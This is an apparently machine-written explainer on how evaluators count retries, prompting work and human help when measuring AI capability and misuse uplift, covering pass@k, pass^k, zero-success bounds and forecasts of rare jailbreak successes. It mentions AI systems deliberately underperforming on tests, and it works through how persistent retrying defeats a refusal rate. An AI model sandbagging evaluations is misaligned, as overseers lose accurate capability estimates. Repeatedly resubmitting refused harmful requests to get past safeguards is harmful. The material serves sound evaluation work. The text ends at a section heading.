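# Counting attempts, prompting work and human selection in AI capability and uplift evaluations

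## What it means to say that a model can do a task

Developers, governments and independent researchers test AI models to learn what they can do, and above all whether they could help someone cause serious harm. The result depends on how much effort goes into getting a success. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a practice server and read out a hidden password, and it succeeds in about one run in fifty. A run is one independent try at a task from a fresh start, with no memory of earlier tries. Someone who needs the break-in to work on demand will say the model cannot do it, because it fails 98% of the time, but someone who can pay for two hundred runs and can see at once whether the server has opened will almost certainly get in. Both descriptions of the model are accurate, but they assume different amounts of iteration effort, which is everything people put into getting one success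 from a model: repeated tries, work on prompts and tools, selection among outputs, and direct human help.

Published usage also varies. In its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote that models "can now complete" hour-long software tasks, and gave a success rate above 40%. Models have long since passed that rate, but the wording shows that "can" may cover a task on which a model fails about half the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026), a paper on how training changes reasoning in language models, is stricter. It treats a success probability below about 0.023 as incapability and reserves "capable" for tasks that a model solves reliably within a computing budget. A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts, a rate of 0.02, would therefore count as incapable. Such a threshold excludes success by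 luck, as when a program typing random characters eventually hits on a password. But an attacker who gets into a server on the fiftieth try has little reason to care whether the model was skilled or lucky.

### Evaluations, uplift studies and thresholds

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can and cannot do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, use the term only for tests of the system itself, not for studies with human subjects. Even so, evaluators rarely test a model on its own. They usually add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated prompts so that it can act as an agent and work through a task in many steps. On the practice server, the scaffold passes the model's commands to the machine and returns the results. For each run, the evaluators also decide how many submissions, or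 answers, the model may hand in, and they set a token budget, which is the most text, measured in word pieces or "tokens", that it may read and write. Carro and colleagues count settings, tools and budgets as part of an evaluation's "operational context". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, likewise define capabilities as the tasks that a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions".

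Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and generating several candidate answers and selecting the best. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is, and a skilled user may later get better results from it than the testers did.

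Uplift studies measure how much better people do with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as the internet. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes a common design in which one group gets AI tools and a control group has ordinary internet access. Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, use it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while AISI ties it to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and when it does, it means changes between versions of a model, not changes in human performance.

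How much uplift a model provides can depend on the user as well as on the model's own success rate. The model that succeeds once in fifty attempts may help a beginner a great deal but add nothing to the work of an expert who breaks into such servers weekly. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends that developers report scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together.

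A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe the usual procedure in *Declare and Justify* (2024). Evaluators identify a way AI could cause harm and the abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. They then design stand-in tasks for those early abilities and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, the developer stops development or deployment until sufficient precautions are in place. A forum post, *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, recommends that developers turn each threshold into a score on a test. It suggests that those who can't should at least set a lower score that triggers a reassessment of the risks. Any such score needs a rule for how many runs and how much human help to allow. If the threshold is the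 ability to break into a server, a model that succeeds in one run out of fifty could be above or below it, depending on that rule.

### Why the same model succeeds and fails

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most probable token, runs differ in practice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) attributes the remaining variation to the programs that run the model and to the environment in which it acts, where tools and timing may vary between runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes part of the mechanism. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch can alter the order of the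 arithmetic and therefore the rounding errors. A tiny rounding error can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the software picks. Providers also sometimes release a newer version of a model under the same name, so runs from different weeks may test different models.

Small differences then grow, because everything the model has written so far becomes part of its input. It may start with the server's login page in one run and a scan for open connections in another, and after twenty steps the two runs have little in common. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to the "flaky tests" of ordinary software, which pass one time and fail the next although nobody has changed the program. A single failure is therefore weak evidence of inability. It may come from chance, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answer, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop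 for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats it as an observation rather than a diagnosis.

Averages over many tasks can hide how much a model's results vary between attempts at the same task. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an invented model that makes four attempts at each of ten tasks and at first solves nine of them every time. If it loses three of those tasks outright and still solves the other six on every attempt, more attempts will not recover the three. If it instead becomes erratic, solving each of the nine on some attempts but none on all four, a user who keeps trying can still get all nine solved. A low score is ambiguous in the same way. A model that always solves the same one task in fifty and a model that solves every task once in fifty runs both average 2%, but only the second improves with repeated attempts.

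### Four kinds of iteration effort

In repeated runs, the model does the work. The evaluator or user only has to pay for the computing and wait, which takes hardly any skill. Each new success requires more runs, so someone who wants to enter a second server should expect to pay for about fifty more. A failed run on a practice server has no consequence beyond the computing cost, but on a real server it may alert the defenders, and evaluators' cost figures never include that risk.

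Refining prompts and scaffolds takes skilled human work, most of it before the runs that are counted. Evaluators do this work during testing, and developers and users continue it after release. Most of it only has to be done once. A prompt that raises the success rate from one in fifty to one in five will keep doing so on similar servers, and anyone who obtains a copy can use it without repeating the work. But AISI describes current elicitation methods as often "poorly transferable across models and tasks", so the work may have to be repeated for a new model.

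How hard it is to select a successful output depends on the task. When a model is trying to get into a server, a password that works identifies the successful run. When a model writes fifty plans for a laboratory experiment, no such signal exists, and the user has to judge the plans or find an outside expert who can. This judgment is needed for every success and may cost far more than the runs did. The user may also be unable to make it, and a beginner who can't tell which one of the fifty plans is sound could be little better off than a beginner with no plans.

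Direct help means that a person steps in while the model is working to correct a wrong turn, supply a missing fact or carry out a physical step. The helper may be the user or an outside expert, and the model needs help again for each new success. Help also makes it harder to tell how much of the success to credit to the model. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno asks what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish, and wants evaluations to record the human interventions still needed.

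One of these kinds of effort can turn into another. An expert who tells the model mid-run to look at the log files is helping it directly. If an evaluator then writes the same advice into the standing prompt, it becomes refinement, and every later run gets it without further help from the expert. An evaluation that describes only its final runs will leave out the human effort behind that advice.

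### Three families of protocol

The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Evaluators use it to assess what a model can achieve without human help when someone is willing to run the task k times and can recognise a success. The stricter measure pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed, and it suits a user who needs the model to work every time. Bjarnason and colleagues treat pass@k as an optimistic bound on performance and pass^k as a pessimistic one. Neither measure accounts for the time a person spent writing the prompt.

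Studies of time to success measure how long people work before they first succeed at a task, and compare the times with and without the model. They treat participants who never succeed as cut off at the end of the study, since nobody knows how much longer they would have needed. The measured time includes rewording prompts, starting again and reading bad answers, but a single figure in hours does not show how much time went to each. It also leaves out any work done before timing began.

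In an expert-assisted protocol, a skilled person guides the model, chooses among its outputs or works with it. Evaluators use this design to learn how far a model can get with a task when the user's lack of skill doesn't limit it. Because the expert and the model succeed together, evaluators can't credit any of the success to the model unless they know what the expert would have achieved alone, or at least what help the expert gave.

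### Lower and upper bounds on ability

Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much under the conditions of the test, which gives a lower bound on its ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound, or a limit on what the model can do, because failing to bring out an ability is not strong evidence that the model lacks it.

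Chance accounts for some of the difficulty. A tester who runs the one-in-fifty model ten times will see no successes about four times in five. More runs help. If the runs are independent and the set-up stays the same, 150 failures in a row would make a success rate of one in fifty or higher unlikely. Elicitation is the harder problem. A better prompt or scaffold, further training or a new way of working with the model may produce successes that the old set-up would not have produced in ten thousand runs. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators have no principled method for telling whether they have reached a model's best performance.

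A lower bound on a model's abilities can justify adding safeguards, since one success at a realistic level of effort is reason enough. Deciding to do without safeguards requires an upper bound, because the developer is then relying on the claim that nobody will get the dangerous result from the model. A list of things testers saw the model do cannot support that claim. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that safeguards must cover more than the abilities evaluators have seen, although nobody can be certain how much more.

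Read strictly, the argument would leave every decision to release a model without safeguards unsupported. For misuse by humans, it would be enough to show the narrower claim that no attacker with a given skill and budget can get the result. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle show this if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, for instance because they had access to versions of the model without safety training. They do not think current evaluations meet this condition. Nor do they accept the same for AI systems that act on their own aims, since such a system might use abilities that no human tester had brought out, or perform badly in the test on purpose.

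The narrower claim holds only for the attackers it specifies. AISI notes that attackers differ in their skill in applying elicitation techniques, in the subject knowledge needed to write good prompts and assess the outputs, and in their access to computing power. A developer can therefore learn little about what a state intelligence service could do with the model from an upper bound for a beginner with a laptop. If someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), attackers can do nearly everything the evaluators did, and can continue long after the evaluation has ended.

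## Repeated runs and the pass@k measure

The simplest way to put more effort into a model is to run it again. Suppose a model breaks into the practice server in a share p of its runs, and the outcome of one run has no bearing on the next. All of k runs then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the model that succeeds once in fifty runs, the formula gives a 2% chance of at least one success in a single run, 64% in 50 runs and 98% in 200. It applies only when each run starts fresh, because the chance of success is no longer fixed if the model has access to its earlier failures or gets feedback on them. It also assumes that someone will recognise the success, and it ignores what each run costs.

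Programming meets these conditions well, and pass@k became standard there first. In 2021 Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI released HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. A programmer with such tests can let a model write a hundred programs and keep one that passes. The HumanEval work also supplied the formula that evaluators still use to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs, according to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025).

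### Estimating pass@k

Evaluators do not know p. They only know that c of their n runs succeeded, and they estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the share of groups of k runs in which every run failed. With 20 runs and 2 successes, there are 15,504 ways to choose five runs, and 8,568 of them miss both successes, so pass@5 is about 0.45.

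The five runs must all be different, so when an evaluator draws them one at a time from the twenty, each failure drawn makes a success more likely on the next draw. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into the first formula gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 0.41, but this ignores that effect. It treats the runs as if the evaluator put each one back before drawing the next, so that the same failure could turn up twice.

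The shortcut also underestimates pass@k on average. Suppose two evaluators each run a model twenty times, its true success rate is 10%, and one sees no successes while the other sees four. Both counts are two away from the expected two, but the shortcut's estimates of pass@5 are 0 and 0.67, which are 0.41 too low and only 0.26 too high. The estimator corrects this by giving slightly higher values whenever there are some successes. Over many repeated evaluations it averages exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out. It works only when k is no larger than n, so twenty runs cannot yield an estimate of pass@50.

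### What an average hides

Two models with the same average success rate can have very different pass@k scores. A model that solves each of ten tasks in 10% of its runs has a pass@10 of about 65%, while one that always solves one of the tasks and never the other nine has a pass@10 of 10%. Evaluators therefore have to estimate pass@k for each task and then average the results. If they put the overall average into the formula, they would get 65% for both models.

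The measure pass^k is stricter than pass@k because it requires all k runs to succeed. For a single task it equals p^k, where p is the probability that one run succeeds. Given c successes in n runs, its estimator is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured both on a large scale. They ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A run counted as a success only if it left the company's databases in exactly the right state, with no stray changes. Another language model played the customer, and its wording varied between runs. The results for five of the models, with pass^20 computed from the number of tasks that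 a model solved in all 20 runs, were:

| Model | Average success rate | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks in every run and 147 in none, while Kimi-K3 solved 68 in every run and 31 in none. Extra runs therefore help Kimi-K3 a lot and GPT-6 Astra only a little. Claude Opus 5 leads on the average and on pass^20, but on pass@20 it falls behind Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model. Which model is the most capable depends on how many tries the user gets and how many of them must succeed.

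Li and colleagues themselves report somewhat higher pass^20 values for most models, such as 17.6% for Kimi-K3, because they estimate pass^k by raising each task's observed success rate to the power k. This method overstates pass^k, but they prefer it because the unbiased estimator gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart.

Flaws in a test can lower pass^k or inflate pass@k. Li and colleagues count network errors and other technical faults as failures. If such faults spoiled one run in a hundred, even a perfect model would reach a pass^20 of only 82%, though its pass@20 would barely change. If a grader wrongly accepted one bad answer in a hundred, a model that can't do the task would have a 63% chance of being credited with at least one success over 100 runs.

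### When to ask for one success and when for all

Measuring whether at least one of k attempts succeeds is appropriate when failures matter little and one success is enough. Someone who needs one working password, or one program that exploits a software flaw, loses little on failed runs and can keep using the result that worked. If failed attempts alert the defenders, the measure still applies, but k should be smaller, perhaps one or two.

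The share of tasks a model completes on every run is the right measure when nobody checks each result or when a failed run does harm. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on simulated banking work, with eight runs per task. On one task, all four models charged a customer twice for the same fees in most of their runs. A bank could not accept that error just because another run was correct. Of the 25 tasks that involved talking to a simulated employee, Grok 4.7 completed 22 at least once but none in all eight runs. GPT-6.1 Sol completed only 14 at least once, but it completed 5 in all eight runs. For a bank that wants an agent to handle its accounts unsupervised, GPT-6.1 Sol is the better of two poor choices.

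The gap between pass@k and pass^k also indicates whether further runs solve more tasks. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 were equal on one group of tasks. It had solved each of those tasks either in all three runs or in none, so the second and third runs solved no tasks that the first had not.

Repeated runs of a safeguard test can measure both pass^k for refusals and pass@k for harmful answers. If a model refuses a harmful request with probability r, it refuses k times in a row with probability r^k, and a persistent user gets at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − r^k. If a model refuses 99% of the time, someone who sends the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer. Because an attacker needs only one success, the developer needs a high pass^k for refusals.

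### Noise and dependence between runs

Few evaluations use twenty runs per task, and many use one. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a single run can be. Agents had to repair software, including 29 faults in computer games, and could operate the running programs as well as edit the code. GPT-6 Astra repaired 37.9% of the game faults in its first run, 50.6% on average over three runs, and 62.1% in at least one of the three. The extra tries therefore added 11.5 percentage points to its average result. Measured from the first run alone, which was unlucky, the gain would have been 24 points.

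Estimates of pass@k are noisiest when k is close to n, the number of runs. If an evaluator makes ten runs at one task and estimates pass@10, the estimate can only be 0% or 100%. For a task with a true success rate of 10%, the true pass@10 is 65%, and the estimate has a standard error of 48 points. The observed success rate from the same ten runs has a standard error of about 9 points. Averaging over many tasks or making more runs reduces the noise. With 100 runs, the standard error of pass@10 falls to about 12 points.

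The same thing happens with pass^k. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 ways to choose eight of those runs includes no failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* wrongly concludes that eight users in a row have only a 2.2% chance of good service. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, their chance is 17%. With ten runs, the estimator can produce only 0, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. These estimates average out to the correct value over many evaluations, but a single estimate may be far off.

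Both formulas also require the runs to be independent, with the same chance of success each time. Rupawalla notes that pass^k can be read as a forecast for fresh runs only if this condition holds. Evaluators commonly break it by using one wording of the task throughout. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) compared models' scores on the original wording of eight sets of questions with their scores over many rewordings. For seven small open-weight models, the scores differed systematically in 38 of 56 comparisons, and in the worst cases the score on the original wording was 15 points too high or too low.

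Repeating a run does not remove an error caused by the prompt's wording. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time with half of all reasonable wordings and never with the other half, for an average of 10%. A user who picks a new wording at random for each of ten runs has a 65% chance of at least one success. A user who picks one wording at random and uses it for all ten runs has a 45% chance, and if the wording is a bad one, more runs will not help. Evaluators who repeat a single prompt have the same problem as the second user, and may mistake a bad wording for a task that the model cannot do.

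### The Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing pass@k with a direct estimate of the success rate. They start from a prior, which describes how plausible each success rate is before any runs, and update it with the results. If the prior treats all rates between 0 and 100% as equally likely, the estimate after c successes in n runs is (c + 1) / (n + 2). The method also gives a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability. For 2 successes in 20 runs, the estimate is 14% and the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 30%. They argue that evaluators should not declare one model better than another while their intervals overlap.

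They tested the method by ranking 11 models on four mathematics contests, with 80 runs per question. On one contest, the method's ranking settled into its final order after about 27 runs on average, while rankings by pass@k took about 49. On another, the figures were 44 and 70. On the other two, rankings by pass@k often did not settle.

The comparison is weaker evidence against pass@k than it seems. Hariri and colleagues treated the ranking by average success over all 80 runs as the correct order, and that ranking is mathematically the same as the one their own method produces. Pass@k measures something else, so its ranking may differ for good reason. On Li and colleagues' office tasks, Kimi-K3 ranks below Claude Opus 5 on average success but above it on pass@20, and more runs would probably not reconcile the two rankings. An evaluator who switched to the average would no longer be measuring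 what a persistent attacker could achieve.

The intervals are still worth adopting, and evaluators can use them with pass@k by putting both ends of the interval for the success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k. For 2 successes in 20 runs, pass@5 then lies between 14% and 84%. The standard estimator gives a single figure of 45% for the same runs, which doesn't show how uncertain the result is for a single task after only twenty runs. Hariri and colleagues also object that no exact formula exists for the uncertainty of pass@k, but Li and colleagues have since supplied one for the standard error.

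### What zero successes prove

Evaluations of dangerous abilities often end without a single success. The standard estimator then gives zero for every k, which, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework* points out, does not mean that the true success rate is zero. The useful question is how high the rate could be without making the result surprising. If a model fails n times in a row, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is the value of p at which such a streak would have a probability of only 5%:

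(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 30 failures, p is about 9.5%. (For larger n, 3/n is a good approximation.) Thirty failures are therefore compatible with a success rate that would give anyone who ran the model ten times a 63% chance of breaking into the server.

Increasing n lowers the limit but does not change this relation. Whatever the number of failures, the data remain compatible with a 63% chance of at least one success in a third as many further runs, and a 95% chance in the same number again. To show that an attacker has little chance, evaluators have to make far more runs than the attacker will. For example, to say with 95% confidence that an attacker with ten runs has at most a 5% chance of success, they need about 585 consecutive failures, or 58 for each of the attacker's runs. For an attacker with 1,000 runs, they need more than 58,000.

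An upper limit is a worst case rather than a best guess. Under the uniform prior of Hariri and colleagues, the estimated success rate after 30 failures is 1 in 32, or about 3%, and the chance of at least one success in the next ten runs is 24%. The same 30 failures can therefore yield a pass@10 of 0, 24% or 63%, depending on whether the evaluator reports the standard estimate, a Bayesian prediction or the upper limit. The zero is the least useful because it would be the same after ten failures or ten thousand. The 24% depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior treats a success rate above 50% as just as likely as one below it, which is too generous to the model if the task is to design a working weapon and too strict if the task is routine programming. The upper limit has an advantage for decisions about safeguards because evaluators don't have to agree on a prior to use it.

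All three figures apply only to the model and set-up tested. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework* adds that pass@k neither predicts nor puts an upper bound on what the model could do after further training, which can make rare successes frequent.

### Forecasting rare successes

A company whose model answers millions of requests a day cannot test it on that scale before release, so it has to extrapolate from a few hundred or a few thousand runs. In 2024, success seemed to grow regularly enough with repeated sampling to make this possible. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once. Coverage often rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each tenfold increase in samples added a similar number of solved problems.

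For a single task, pass@k levels off. If a model solves the task once in 1,000 runs on average, pass@k is about 10% at 100 runs, 63% at 1,000 and almost 100% at 10,000. The steady growth comes from combining tasks with different success rates. A large collection contains tasks that the model solves one time in ten, one in a hundred, one in a thousand and so on, and every tenfold increase in runs makes it likely to solve another group of them. Growth at large k therefore depends almost entirely on how many tasks have success rates close to zero. Kazdan and colleagues point out that whether a model solves an easy task 25% or 75% of the time hardly affects this growth.

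Forecasters at first extrapolated pass@k by fitting a straight line to its logarithm against the logarithm of k. Kazdan and colleagues list several faults in this method. The points on the curve all come from the same runs, so they are not the independent observations the method requires, and some are much noisier than others. The slope may also differ between the early and later parts of the curve. In their tests, some of the extended lines rose above 100%.

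Their own method estimates how success rates are spread across the tasks. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a two-parameter family of curves that can peak near 0, near 1, at both ends or in the middle. They choose the parameters that best fit the observed successes and failures, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the resulting curve. Because the hard tasks determine the result, they give each new run to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts.

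Kazdan and colleagues checked the forecasts against records of 10,000 attempts at each of more than a hundred problems in programming, mathematics and jailbreaking (getting a model to answer requests it should refuse). Their method came closest to the true values across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the older methods' error. In a simulation with 64 tasks and a total of only 256 runs, it forecast pass@1000 with a typical error of about a quarter of a percentage point, compared with 17 points for an earlier method with the runs spread evenly across tasks. The simulation was a favourable case because the success rates actually followed a beta distribution.

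The assumption of a beta distribution matters most where evaluators of dangerous abilities would want to rely on it. The distribution implies that a model has some chance of succeeding at every task, so the forecast always approaches 100% as the number of runs grows. Kazdan and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an artificial set in which half the tasks are easy and half are impossible. The true pass@k levels off at 50%, but when they divide a small number of runs equally among the tasks, their method treats impossible tasks as hard ones and its forecast is too high. Concentrating the runs on the hard tasks corrects most of the error. They also could not detect success rates below one in 10,000 with their data, and they acknowledge that large developers need forecasts for values of k several orders of magnitude higher than theirs.

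*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that users send different prompts. Each prompt has its own elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger group of users will find more effective prompts. A test with 1,000 prompts shows roughly how effective the best prompt in a thousand is, but the developer needs to know how effective the best in a hundred thousand is.

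To find out, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory suggests that the highest score should grow linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. They tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 model-written prompts for each substance. In most of these experiments they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers and counting the harmful ones.

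When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. For the single most effective prompt, the average error across all their settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler statistical model. Their method underestimated the true value 34% of the time and the simpler model 72%, which matters because an underestimate gives a developer false reassurance. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

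A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can be enough to show that a behaviour absent from a test of a thousand prompts will probably appear in use. It is too coarse near a threshold, where a tenfold error could be the difference between a 5% and a 50% chance of success. The forecasts also cover only increases of up to three orders of magnitude, and they assume that prompts after release resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues limited their study to attackers who do not adapt. An attacker who rewrites each prompt in response to the last refusal is no longer drawing from the same collection of prompts, so neither their method nor that of Kazdan and colleagues applies.

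## Retries within a run: token budgets and feedback

Pass@k counts a run as a single try, but a long run can contain many. An agent attacking the practice server may test a password, read the error message, search the configuration files, find a second password and test that. If the rules allow several submissions, it can also submit an answer, reconsider and submit another. Because each try builds on the ones before it, later tries may improve as the agent learns about the server, or they may be no better because it is still pursuing a wrong idea from the start.

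The token budget limits how long this can continue. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in long runs the scaffold replaces the older part of the record with a summary, a step called compaction. Without compaction, a run would have to stop when the record grew too long, even if most of the budget were unused.

An agent that gets no feedback has to judge its own work, and revising it can do harm. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the change in accuracy from revision as

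gain = (1 − p)r − pd

Here p is the share of first answers that are correct, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d is the share of correct answers that it spoils. Revision helps only if p is below r/(r + d). If it repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of correct ones, it lowers the score of any model that starts above 80%. In tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one round of self-criticism gained two mathematics problems out of 60 and lost one programming task out of 100. On 160 tasks that involved operating everyday apps, a review after every two steps cut the success rate from 49% to 34%. An agent can't take back an action that has already changed the environment the way it can discard a bad draft of a proof.

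### An experiment with large budgets

At AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured what larger budgets, resubmission and feedback each contribute. Their main experiment covered three generations of two model families: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models worked on five benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks:

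- TerminalBench, with 86 tasks at a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 repairs to real software
- FrontierMath, with 12 expert-level mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, with 100 expert questions from many disciplines
- HealthBench, with 100 difficult medical conversations

Adding existing AISI data from two cybersecurity benchmarks brought the number of models to 12. One benchmark has 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The other, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

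In the main experiment, each model made five runs at every task with oracle feedback and five without. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per run, and a run could include up to 999 submissions. After each submission, the scaffold prompted the model to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. With oracle feedback, the model was also told truthfully whether the submission was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended with the first fully correct answer. Without it, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. To avoid endless repetition, the software stopped a run when a second language model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. The cybersecurity runs all used oracle feedback, with budgets of 50 million tokens for the capture-the-flag tasks and up to 100 million for "The Last Ones".

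The gains, in percentage points and averaged over the six models, were:

| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Resubmission, no feedback | Resubmission, oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +11.7 | +5.3 | +7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +11.9 | +9.3 | +25.2 |
| HealthBench | +0.3 | +12.7 | +15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.3 | +12.7 | +16.0 |
| TerminalBench | +1.3 | +8.4 | +12.4 |

The budget column compares the full budget with the largest one in common use. The software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large, at about 16 million tokens for SWE-Bench Pro and 7 million for TerminalBench. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of its work on budgets, starts the comparison from 1 million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25% on these two benchmarks. HealthBench is a clearer negative result, because its usual budget is only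 16,000 tokens and a budget about 600 times as large added 0.3 points.

Resubmission raised scores on every benchmark. Averaged over both feedback conditions, the gain ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Models made 90% of the gain within three submissions on FrontierMath and HealthBench, three or four on SWE-Bench Pro, and 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. The limit of 999 submissions had little effect because the models usually began to repeat themselves long before they reached it. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs ended in repetition on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third of the runs used up their tokens.

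These gains depend on someone being able to pick out the right submission. Even when models received no feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any submission was correct, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct repair kept it.

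HealthBench scores rose about 14 points with resubmission but barely changed with a larger token budget. The answers are short, so the first few submissions probably fit within the usual 16,000 tokens. Grading errors may also account for part of the gain. McFadyen and colleagues checked a sample of the language model grader's scores against two stronger models. Where those two agreed, the original grade was too high by more than 0.2 in 17% of cases and too low by more than 0.2 in 18%, on a scale of about 0 to 1. They argue that such errors cancel out, which is true when averaging single grades, but the resubmission measure takes the best grade in each run, which favours answers that the grader overrated. This is not a concern on Humanity's Last Exam, because the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

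### When oracle feedback is realistic

Oracle feedback had its largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. Models answered about 24% of the questions correctly at the first submission, about 33% after resubmitting without feedback, and about 50% after resubmitting with it. The only other statistically significant effect on eventual success was on SWE-Bench Pro, and it was much smaller.

A person who asks such a question doesn't know the answer, so they would need an answer key or some other way of checking to reliably reject twelve wrong answers in a row. Each rejection also rules out an answer for the model. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a model that knows nothing can find the right one by its fifth submission. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions for this reason, but a model can still guess its way to an answer such as a small whole number. The gain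 of 9.3 points without feedback is therefore closer to what a user could get, though the user would still have to recognise the right submission.

For an attack on a server, oracle feedback is much more realistic, because an attacker can see whether a password works. McFadyen and colleagues consider it most appropriate where an outside check exists, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof by computer. But many real systems lock an account after a few wrong passwords, so an evaluation that allows 999 guesses would give the agent far more feedback than an attacker could get.

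Software repair is a less clear case. A programmer can run the repaired program and write tests for it, but does not have the benchmark's hidden tests, so oracle feedback gives the model somewhat more information than a user could supply. On SWE-Bench Pro the difference was only about three points, so a score with feedback is close to what a careful user might achieve.

Finding out whether a plan for a laboratory experiment works is slow and expensive, because someone has to carry it out, which may take weeks. An evaluation that instantly marks each plan as right or wrong overstates what a person without a laboratory could get from the model. One that gives no feedback may understate what a well-equipped group could do, since the group could report its failures to the model and ask for a new plan. A few rounds of feedback, limited by how many experiments the group has the time and money to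 run, would be a better test than either.

### One long run or several short ones

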